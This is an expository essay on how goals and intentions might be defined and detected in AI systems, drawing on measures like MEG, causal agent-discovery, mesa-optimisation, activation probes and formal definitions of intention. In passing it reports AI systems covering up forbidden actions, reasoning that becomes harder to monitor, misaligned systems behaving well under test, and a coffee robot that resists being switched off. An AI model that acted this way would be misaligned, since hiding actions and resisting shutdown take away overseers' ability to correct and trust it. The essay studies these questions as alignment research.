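The result on *pseudo-terminal goals* applies when some variables S block every path in the diagram between a system's decisions and a later outcome T, so that knowing the decisions doesn't help predict T once S is known. The system's MEG for the means, S, is then at least as high as its MEG for the end, T. For example, a system that is goal-directed towards the state of the world next week must also be goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow.

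This makes it easier to detect that a system is pursuing something, but harder to tell what its final goal is. For example, if the AI that keeps H's accounts only to buy paperclips does work that affects its paperclip supply only through the state of the accounts, it will score at least as high for good accounts as for paperclips. MEG correctly counts it as aiming at good accounts, but you can't tell from the score that they are only a means to paperclips.

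### Two experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff along the top row. Wind blows it one square further up with probability 0.3. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

One experiment replaced a growing share of a good policy's moves with random ones. With 10% random moves, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. With 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90% both were close to zero.

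In the other experiment, they widened the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A wider goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The values in the right-hand column stay high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks like the policy of an agent that wants only those squares. In the first row, the search found a worse function than the true reward, presumably because it can miss the best one.

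Both results raise problems for MEG as a definition of trying. The optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8, so if the settings were otherwise the same, making one move in ten random removed over nine tenths of the score for the true reward. A few random steps beside a cliff lose a lot of reward, but it would be wrong to say that an agent that aims for the goal nine times in ten has nearly stopped trying to reach it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that consistent failure may come from limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. With four goal squares, MEG gave a higher score to a narrower goal than to the one for which the policy was optimal.

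### The mouse that runs away

A mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always gets it. Its β is minus infinity, and it also scores 0.69 for the utility function that rewards getting cheese. This follows from the theorem about units, because multiplying utilities by any nonzero number, including −1, leaves the score unchanged. An AI system that reliably thwarted H would therefore score as high for H's utility function as one that reliably served H.

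MacDermott and colleagues say this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is accidental. For anyone who disagrees, they offer a signed version of MEG, which is negative whenever the policy does worse than random, so the fleeing mouse gets −0.69. Anyone using MEG to define intent alignment would need the signed version.

The signed measure still fails when an agent has false beliefs. Imagine a mouse that loves cheese but whose nostrils are crossed, so that cheese on the left smells as if it were on the right and the mouse always goes the wrong way. Its policy is identical to the fleeing mouse's, so it scores 0.69 on the unsigned measure and −0.69 on the signed one, which would class it as trying to avoid cheese. This happens because E[U | d, s] is the utility that an action can really be expected to bring, but predicting this mouse's behaviour requires the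 utility that the mouse expects.

Dennett's informal version handles this case better, because it lets an observer attribute a false belief when there is a special explanation for it, such as crossed nostrils. Doing the same formally requires inferring beliefs and goals together. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) attempts this by pairing a goal with the environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. Such a pair is a permissible interpretation if the system's behaviour would be the best way to reach that goal in that environment.

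This is too permissive. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, and that every deterministic policy is the *only* optimal policy for some pair of goal and environment. One can always suppose the system believes that acting in any other way would make it fail forever. They see this as a challenge for approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues, and admit that their own framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which interpretations are better.

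They also describe a case in which an observer who doesn't know an agent's goal would badly misread its beliefs. In a version with H and A, H needs one ticket, and A orders it from a seller who fulfils nine orders in ten but never confirms them. If the order succeeded, nothing A does next matters. A should therefore do whatever would help if the order had failed, so A will seem to an onlooker to be certain that it failed.

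MEG handles plain bad luck better. If the floor is icy but the mouse still goes the way it chose three times in four, the ice only shrinks the difference in utility between the two moves. A mouse that always chooses the side with the cheese still scores 0.69, though it misses the cheese a quarter of the time. But if the ice makes its choice irrelevant, the score drops to 0, even though the mouse runs just as hard.

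### Choosing what to measure

MacDermott and colleagues stress that MEG depends heavily on the choice of target variables. If the targets include the system's own actions and the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. This happens because of the same trivial utility function as in the twitching robot example. They therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful. They recommend targets other than the system's actions, such as the states of its environment.

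Leaving a variable out can be just as misleading, since a system may be strongly directed towards something nobody thought to measure. A low score means the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal, but the system may still have one.

The targets for a system that follows instructions need to include the instruction. Suppose H asks for apples or oranges with equal probability and A always fetches what H asked for. If the only target is the fruit, A seems to choose at random and scores 0. If the targets are the fruit and the request, A scores 0.69 for making them match. The orange fanatic scores 0.69 for oranges and 0 for matching. MEG can therefore represent the difference between the de dicto and de re readings, as long as H's requests vary and the targets include them.

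The score also depends on the environment. A mouse that always turns right scores 0.69 for getting cheese if the cheese is always on the right, but the same mouse scores 0 if the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might be those that keep predicting behaviour after the environment changes, but they leave this to future work.

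Even a correctly identified goal may not predict much in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that aims for the best average outcome and has learned exactly what each of two treatments does. Doctors then want to use it on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything the AI has seen. In one, treatment 1 would work for four fifths of the new patients and treatment 0 for one fifth. In the other, treatment 0 would work for four fifths and treatment 1 for two fifths. An observer who knows the AI's goal and has watched all its decisions still can't tell which treatment it will choose, because that depends on which model it has learned.

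### No cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard use variations on the mouse example to argue that measures like MEG don't capture an objective property. Some of these variations conflict with the theorem that a system has zero MEG with respect to anything it can't affect.

They conclude from their grid with no cheese, where all routes are equally good, that the definition is too permissive, because any agent would count as directed towards anything beyond its influence. But by the theorem, every policy in that grid scores 0. They reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but random behaviour scores 0 in any grid, so it is hard to see how a score of 0 could be a sign of a goal. The problem is instead that MEG is too strict, since a mouse that searches an empty maze is trying to find cheese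 but scores 0.

They also imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move. They accept that the theorem may already deal with this case. The upper bound also deals with it, because a stone has only one possible action, which makes the bound log 1 = 0.

In a third case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the theorem applies depends on how one models the situation, because the mouse's choices can lead to different states with the same utility. They are right about the theorem's wording, which requires the diagram to have no path from the mouse's move to its utility. But the proof requires only that every policy have the same expected utility, which is true here. The mouse therefore scores 0 for the goal of ending up in the black hole, however one draws the diagram. It could score more for a different utility function,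 such as one that rewards falling in from the left.

The theorem doesn't answer their objection about granularity, because the mouse can affect all the goals in question. It might want the cheese, only the protein in it, legal ownership of it, or just to keep it from other mice. Where these outcomes always occur together, the corresponding utility functions make the same predictions and get the same score. An experimenter can separate some of them, for example by offering the protein alone, but there is always a finer distinction to draw. The problem also arises in practice. In CliffWorld, the search settled on a narrower goal than the one the policy was built to reach.

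The last example has two mice, each of which responds to the other when deciding where to go. If mouse *a* walks away from the cheese, *b* has to work out whether *a* is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG is defined only for diagrams without loops, and the diagram for this example has one. The theorem doesn't apply either, because each mouse can affect who gets the cheese. An observer who already knew how *b* responds to each move could treat *b* as part of *a*'s surroundings and compute a score for *a*, but this would miss any reasoning by *a* about how *b* might change its strategy. H and A are in much the same position as the mice, since people adapt to their assistants.

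### Is a goal in the eye of the beholder?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency in general depends on the observer's frame, much as Rajcic and Søgaard think goals depend on the observer's model. An observer has to decide where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables to consider, what counts as pursuing a goal and what counts as adapting, and they argue that these choices are arbitrary. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have that as its goal. They suggest that Dennett's stance might supply a rule for choosing between frames, based on how well each predicts or explains behaviour.

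Two observers who agree on the policy, the environment and the utility function will compute the same MEG, so the score isn't a matter of opinion even though it depends on a frame. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the measure on these grounds, arguing that it makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated objectives. Dennett's remark about the stance applies here too, since observers can choose what to test but not the result. H also has a good reason to prefer frames that include the things H cares about.

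The case is harder when two interpretations predict equally well. Dennett accepts that this can happen and holds that no further fact then makes one of them correct. But H still needs to know whether the bookkeeper is only working for paperclips. Dennett could reply that the two interpretations were never equally good, because they make different predictions about what the bookkeeper would do if the wages stopped. That seems right, but it makes A's present goal depend on what A would do in a situation that nobody has observed. Bellot and colleagues' medical AI shows how little past behaviour may reveal about what a system would do in such a situation.

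## Can a goal be found in a system's causes and inner workings?

To find out whether the bookkeeper cares about H's accounts or only about paperclips, we can do more than study its past behaviour. We can change its circumstances and see whether it adapts, or look inside it for something that works as a goal. Researchers have based definitions of a goal on each approach.

### Moving the cheese and changing the ice

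In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is the mouse on the icy floor. Three variables describe each round: the direction the mouse chooses (D), the square it ends up in (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U). Each variable also has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how it depends on the others:

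- the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy;
- the mechanism of X is the ice, which lets the mouse go the way it chose with probability p = 0.75;
- the mechanism of U is the placing of the cheese, which is on the right with probability q = 0.9.

Pushing the mouse to the left once changes X but not the ice. If an experimenter changes the ice for every future round, the mouse can learn about the change through practice and choose a new policy. The detection procedure changes the mechanisms and records how the policy responds. Suppose the mouse always makes the best choice.

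| Ice | Cheese | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | What the mouse does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75 | q = 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Chooses right |
| p = 0.75 | q = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Chooses left |
| p = 0.25 | q = 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Chooses left, so as to slip right |
| p = 0.75 or 0.25 | A coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it is | 0.5 | 0.5 | Ignores the change in the ice |
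| A coin toss decides where the mouse goes | q = 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Ignores the change in the cheese |

The procedure then has three steps:

1. Find out what the policy responds to, by varying one mechanism and holding the others fixed. The first three rows show that the mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese.
2. Find out what the mouse values for its own sake. When its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to the ice, so its position was only a means. Getting cheese has no further consequences in this model, so there is nothing to disconnect.
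3. Check that the mouse responds because its choice has consequences. When its choice no longer affects where it goes, it stops responding to the cheese.

The link from the cheese to the policy passes the last two tests, which makes it a *terminal* link. The procedure therefore labels D as a decision and U as the utility that D serves. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct diagram under five assumptions. One assumption is that agents always choose optimally, so the proof doesn't cover a mouse that goes the right way only eight times in ten. That mouse's policy would also change if the cheese moved.

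This approach gets several of the test cases right. A mouse searching an empty maze has zero MEG for finding cheese, but with this approach the experimenter can put cheese back and see whether the mouse's policy changes. The excited mouse wouldn't adapt its slide, so it doesn't count as trying to slide.

The procedure can also separate means from ends. Suppose H promises the paperclip-maker the same wage whatever state the accounts are in, then switches to software that reverses the debit and credit columns. If the paperclip-maker doesn't adapt, good accounts were only a means to its wage. But this test works only if the paperclip-maker believes the promise. If it suspects that H will stop paying for bad work, it will still adapt, and good accounts will look like something it values for their own sake.

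### What the diagram leaves out

A thermostat is a harder case because it would behave as before if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same about reinforcement learning, in which training usually produces a fixed policy that won't adapt to a new environment without retraining.

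This is awkward for intent alignment, because H uses the trained system, not the training process. It is less awkward for a language model. If H tells the model that the columns have switched and it changes its entries, it has adapted without retraining.

The researcher also has to choose the variables, say which are mechanisms and work out how to change them. If the diagram includes the mouse's position but not the cheese, the procedure will label the position as a utility. A diagram of the paperclip-maker that left out paperclips would make the accounts look like its final goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the model includes.

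The goals that a diagram shows also depend on its level of detail. In an *actor-critic* system, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest. A detailed diagram shows two agents, an actor that pursues high ratings and a critic that pursues accurate predictions, while a coarser one shows a single agent that pursues reward. Christiano had pointed out that if only the critic is shown as an agent, the system doesn't seem to be trying to influence the reward, although intuitively it is. As with the imitation and the oracle, the answer depends on where someone draws the boundary.

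If A shared H's goal completely, the procedure could not tell the two apart in the diagram. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one payoff, so the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

Even a correct diagram shows only whether a variable is a utility. It doesn't measure how strongly the system pursues that variable, which MEG was designed to do. It also doesn't show whether the system seeks or avoids it. A mouse that flees from cheese changes its policy whenever the cheese moves, just as a mouse that likes cheese does, so the two would have the same diagram. H would need to look at the system's choices to tell a helper from a saboteur.

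The diagrams can still reveal influence that is easy to miss. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a recommender system for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, so that the system would gain nothing by changing those opinions. But engineers often build such models from past clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that if content influenced people differently, the model's predictions would change, which would change the recommendations. They take this as a sign that the system is influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

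### A search with a score

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

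Hubinger and colleagues call a trained system that is itself an optimiser a *mesa-optimiser*, and the objective it uses in its search its *mesa-objective*. They distinguish this from its *behavioural objective*, which is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from its behaviour. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, though a trivial one like the twitching robot's. Hubinger's definition of intent alignment, which Carlsmith cites, uses the behavioural objective. A version based on the mesa-objective wouldn't apply to a system that doesn't search.

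A mouse that plans its route and one that looks up every move in a table behave identically if the table contains exactly the moves the planner would make, but only the planner has a goal on the structural definition. Whoever filled in the table may have searched for good moves, much as the designer of the bottle cap searched for a good shape. *Discovering Agents* could classify the table differently. If the table had entries for every kind of ice and every position of the cheese, and the mouse could tell which applied, its behaviour would adapt as the planner's does.

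Such tables quickly become impractical. On a grid of 40 squares, the mouse and the cheese can occupy 40 × 39 = 1,560 combinations of positions. If each of the other 38 squares may or may not contain a wall, the table needs 1,560 × 2³⁸ entries, or about 430 trillion. A small system that handles all these grids must be doing something other than looking up entries in a table.

The system needn't be searching, though. A mouse might sniff in four directions and go where the smell is strongest. One could call this a search over four moves with smell as the objective, or just a reflex. The definition doesn't specify how much searching is enough. Hubinger and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them.

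Requiring an explicit objective can also exclude systems that people could reasonably describe as trying to do something. An AI bookkeeper might have hundreds of separate habits. One matches receipts to payments, another queries odd dates, another checks the totals, and together they correct almost any error. Nothing inside the system represents "accurate accounts", so it has no goal under the structural definition, but H could reasonably say that it is trying to keep the accounts accurate.

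Real mice may be somewhat like this bookkeeper. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it, citing a neuroscience study which found that mice encode how far they have progressed through a task. They also argue that the environment partly determines what a goal is. They say a mouse can be searching for cheese even if it is only aware of searching for something yellow.

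That example seems to favour looking inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might go to either. If the yellow-seeking mouse met a white cheese and a lemon, an observer who knew only that it had been finding cheese would wrongly predict that it would go to the cheese. H needs to know beforehand whether the mouse is after cheese or yellow things.

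Finding an objective inside a system also requires learning how the system uses it. Suppose a researcher finds that a mouse's brain stores a number for each square. The numbers measure how attractive the squares are if the mouse seeks high ones, and how unattractive they are if it seeks low ones. Knowing how the numbers are used partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann, whose pairs of planners and rewards are indistinguishable from outside. If changing the stored numbers changed the mouse's route, the researcher could rule out an indifferent planner.

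### Training a detector for goals

Nobody programs a neural network's objective into a labelled part of it, so researchers have tried training a second program, called a *classifier* or *probe*, to recognise goals from the network's activity. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, began with three ways of generating a policy:

- choose a policy at random;
- choose a reward function at random, then find a near-optimal policy for it;
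- do the same with a *sparse* reward function, which gives almost no reward except in a few places.

The idea is that a policy is goal-directed if it looks more like the product of a reward function than of chance. To compare a policy π from a random reward function with one chosen at random, they define

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

If both origins are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns this into

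G(π) = P(random reward | π) / (1 − P(random reward | π)).

A classifier only has to estimate the probability on the right. If it is 80% confident that a policy came from a reward function, G is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The same formula can compare sparse rewards with ordinary ones, which should show whether a policy looks far ahead.

Xu and Rivera tested this on 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach. Policies that kept moving and kept their options open scored higher. This fits the worry that goal-directed systems will seek power, but it also means that something like Dennett's lectern, whose only supposed goal is to stay put, would look undirected. A high G suggests that a policy optimises some reward, but it doesn't identify that reward, which could be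 for helping H or for thwarting H.

They then trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on a set of maths problems. They trained some copies on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others on just one random token per example, as an analogue of sparse reward. A classifier learned to distinguish the two groups by their internal activations. On models trained with a different set of maths problems, it ranked those trained on one token per example as the most sparsely trained, followed by those trained on ten and then those trained on all of them.

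Rajcic and Søgaard object that a probe of this kind learns from whatever examples its designers consider goal-directed, and that nobody has an exact criterion for whether it has generalised correctly. This objection is especially serious here because, although a sparse reward in a maze forces an agent to plan ahead, predicting one random token requires no more planning than predicting all of them. The classifier may only detect how much training signal a model received, which would also explain why the ten-token models scored in the middle.

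A more general objection is that different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. However, they used the raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera's classifier uses activations from the running model. Someone could presumably tell the networks apart by running them on both tasks, so the experiment shows only that the difference is hard to detect from the weights.

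### A language model's map of a maze

Arghal and colleagues combined internal and behavioural evidence in a more informative experiment. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid by moving one square at a time, and they gave it a complete map in text. The 300 grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and in layout from open floors to mazes. The model attempted each grid ten times.

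On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but only 66.6% of its moves in full mazes were optimal. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time.

Even when there was no door and the key was useless, the model picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. If so, the model was to some extent pursuing something nobody had asked for.

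To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it began reasoning. A small neural network probe was correct for about 70% of squares, and for 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, compared with only 39.1% for a linear probe on those grids. The resulting maps often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal and missed many walls, but the best guess for the goal or the model's position was on average less than two squares from the correct square.

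These maps let the researchers separate bad decisions from bad information. If the goal is to the right but the decoded map places it above the model, moving up is a mistake on the real grid but sensible on the map. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes were optimal moves on its decoded map. A behavioural test would count all of them against the hypothesis that the model was trying to reach the goal. The internal evidence suggests that in many cases it was trying but, like the apple-buyer, had the wrong idea of where things were.

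The percentage needs some caution because, on an open floor, two of the four possible moves usually lead towards any given square, so some mistakes would look optimal even on an arbitrary wrong map. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the decoded map did, with about 87% of moves optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this difference to reducing a blurry map to one position each for the goal and the model. When they allowed several candidate positions, the map matched more moves than the real grid did, but this also made it easier for a move to count as correct.

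They also looked for plans, using another probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. After the model had finished reasoning, the best version of the probe got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning and 25% for a random guess. The probe predicted the first five moves better from activations from before reasoning, getting all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The maps also became less accurate after reasoning, falling from about 75% to 60%. The model seems to shift from representing the whole route roughly to representing the next step more precisely.

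But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was elsewhere. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had found the map, didn't change the model's moves. Replacing them in every layer at once changed its moves, but only when they did so at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. They couldn't show that the representations they had decoded caused the behaviour.

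The probes also revealed more about the model's beliefs than its desires, since a model told to avoid the goal square would also need to know where the square was. The researchers knew the model's intended goal because they had written the instructions. The decoded maps helped them judge how well its moves fitted that goal, which is much easier than finding an unknown one.

### How far interpretability has come

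Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, is advancing quickly, but it can't yet produce a list of a model's goals. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into simpler parts. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

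Part of the reason is that investigators already need answers. After AI systems attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, investigators wanted to know what the systems had been "thinking". Written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

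One such tool is the Jacobian lens, which identifies concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Research on individual neurons has also progressed. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons in large language models have one main function, though the commentary *I Can See Everything* warns that this doesn't mean interpretability will soon be solved.

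Neither result amounts to finding a goal. If a lens shows the concept "praise" while A is helping H, A might be seeking praise, expecting it or trying to ignore it. Researchers can check their tools on models with a planted objective, but for an ordinary model they have no known objective to check against.

### When structure and behaviour disagree

Suppose A has helped H in every test, but researchers find what seems to be an internal search for ways to win H's praise. Someone who thinks behaviour should determine what A is trying to do can appeal to Dennett's intentional stance. Many different structures could make A helpful, and researchers have to interpret any structure they find. They would call a pattern of activity "praise" only because it occurred when people praised A or talked about praise. If the pattern never affected what A did, there would be little reason to say that A was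 trying to win praise.

The argument for examining A's structure is that tests cover only a small part of what A might do. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with a misaligned goal might behave well because doing so serves that goal. Finding a search for praise inside A would give us reason to expect A to act differently when H couldn't find out who had helped. It could also show which of two motives was causing A's behaviour, which is what matters on Davidson's theory.

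The internal evidence should outweigh a good record in tests when the two conflict, provided that researchers have shown that changing the structure changes what A does. That result tells them something about how A would behave in untested situations, which Dennett could also accept as evidence. Otherwise, they may have found only information that A carries but does not use.

The disagreement is different if A is an enormous lookup table that would help H in every possible situation. Nothing A could do would show that it had no goal, but someone who required an internal search would still deny that it was trying to help. Dennett's answer seems better for intent alignment, because a table that thwarted H in every possible situation would be as dangerous as a planner that did the same.

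## Can intention be defined in a causal model?

Knowing an agent's goal doesn't settle which effects of its actions it intends. The cleaner who uses a quick fluid on H's desk, knowing it will strip the varnish, seems to intend to dissolve the grease but not to strip the varnish.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that a well-known textbook calls the search for a formal definition of intention "the road to hell". Some logicians avoid counting side effects as intended by weakening the rules of inference. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), for example, rejects several principles that would make an agent intend the consequences of whatever it intends. Researchers can instead use a causal model to test for intention by asking what the agent would have done if the effect were going to happen anyway.

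### One bomb and two victims

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) developed this test in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe an agent by the causal models it considers possible, the probability it assigns to each, and a utility function. They assume it maximises expected utility.

In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, so his death is worth 100 to Louis. Going to jail is worth −200. Suppose Louis thinks he has a 10% chance of going to jail if he plants the bomb and none if he doesn't. Planting it is then worth 100 − 20 = 80, and doing nothing is worth 0.

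- If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, so Louis wouldn't plant the bomb.
- If Sibella were going to die anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so he would.

Louis therefore intends to kill Rufus, while Sibella's death is a side effect.

This test fails if Louis wants both of them dead and each death is worth 50. Planting the bomb is still worth 80. If either death were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so he would still plant the bomb to cause the other. He would therefore intend neither death under the simple test. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for a *set* of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would remove his reason to act. With both deaths guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 100, so he intends both.

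In general, an agent that does *a* intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to a set O such that, for some alternative action *a′*,

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed at the values a would have given it),

and no smaller part of O satisfies the inequality. EU is expected utility by the agent's own estimates. The last condition keeps Sibella out of the set when Louis cares only about Rufus.

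Someone also has to choose the alternatives, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the *reference set*. They imagine a philanthropist, Daniel, who values each school and each clinic at 1. One programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, another supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and each costs 1 to run. Daniel chooses the first, which is worth 8. If the second programme is in the reference set, guaranteeing the 5 schools is enough to make him switch, since he would then get 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. Under the definition, he therefore intends to support only schools. If the only alternative is doing nothing, that alternative is worth 5 to him with the schools guaranteed and 4 with the clinics guaranteed, so he would switch only if both were guaranteed. He then intends to support both, which is the sensible answer.

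Intending to affect a variable is different from intending it to take a particular value. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the agent intends the variable to take the value with the highest expected utility among those it thinks its action might produce. So the surgeon intends the patient to survive, even if the patient dies.

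### The user who falls asleep

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that this last step is wrong. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and tries to maximise the time a user spends watching. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the algorithm can tell which. It can recommend the preferred genre or something addictive, and the user will watch either. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm a high reward whatever it recommended.

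The best outcome for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm therefore intends the user to "watch" while asleep, but not while awake. Ward and colleagues point out that this definition can count an agent as intending something it has no influence over, and can fail to count it as intending the outcome it acted for because a better one was possible.

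Their own definition applies to outcomes in particular *settings*. A setting specifies everything outside the agent's control, such as what the user prefers and whether the user falls asleep. An agent with policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if there are a set of variables Y, a set of settings W for each variable, and an alternative policy π̂ such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed in the settings W at the values π would have given it].

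The outcome's variable must be in Y, and the setting must be in that variable's W. The inequality must fail for any smaller Y or W.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the user is asleep on one evening in ten and the app then runs for five hours. On other evenings, the user watches for one hour if the algorithm recommends well. The algorithm then averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 hours per evening. A policy of recommending things the user hates would average 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 hours, but it would also reach 1.4 if the user were guaranteed to watch for an hour on every waking evening. Nothing needs to be guaranteed on the evenings when the user sleeps, so those evenings aren't part of what the algorithm intends. It intends the user to watch while awake and doesn't intend anything about the sleeping user.

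Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. So an agent can't intentionally cause anything it believes it can't influence.

### Intended means

The definition also covers the means an agent uses to reach its goal. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot that has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off in order to fetch coffee. If any of these steps were guaranteed, the robot could skip the work of bringing it about, so it intends all of them. This matters for safety because resisting being switched off is an *instrumental goal*, something an agent pursues because it helps with something else, and many researchers worry that AI systems with very different final goals will share it.

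Researchers had already defined an *instrumental control incentive*, which exists when an agent that acts optimally would gain or lose from controlling a variable separately from its decision's other effects. Ward and colleagues prove that the same two conditions on a causal influence diagram apply to this incentive and to intention. A path must lead from the agent's decision to the variable, and another from the variable to the agent's utility. An outcome that doesn't meet both conditions can't be intentional. An outcome that meets both would be intentional under some probabilities and utilities, but the diagram alone doesn't show whether these are the agent's.

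An engineer could use this result to check a design before building it, but the check is only as reliable as the diagram. If the video algorithm's diagram has no variable for the user's craving, the check can't show that the algorithm intends to create that craving.

### What the apple-buyer needs to represent

Christiano's apple-buyer is a good test of the definition. Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that H wants apples and a 10% chance that H wants oranges. A gains 1 from giving H the right fruit and loses 0.1 by going to the shop. Buying apples is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to A, and staying at home is worth 0. If H were guaranteed to get the right fruit whenever H wanted apples, staying at home would be worth 0.9, which is more than the 0.8 from buying apples. So in the setting where H wants apples, A intentionally gives H what H wants.

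But H wants oranges, so A hasn't given H the right fruit, intentionally or otherwise. Ward and colleagues define only what it is to cause an outcome intentionally, and intent alignment requires a definition of trying. A natural extension is that an agent is trying to bring about an outcome if it would intentionally cause that outcome in at least one setting it considers possible. Under this definition, A is trying to do what H wants, as Christiano says.

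For this to work, A's model of the world must contain:

- a variable for what H wants;
- a variable for what H gets;
- a variable for whether the two match, which affects A's utility.

A can be certain that H wants apples, but its model must still imply that apples would be the wrong fruit if H wanted something else. The orange fanatic fails this test because its utility depends only on oranges, so no path leads from the match to its utility. If someone else had already given H the right fruit, A would stay at home, but the fanatic would still go out for oranges.

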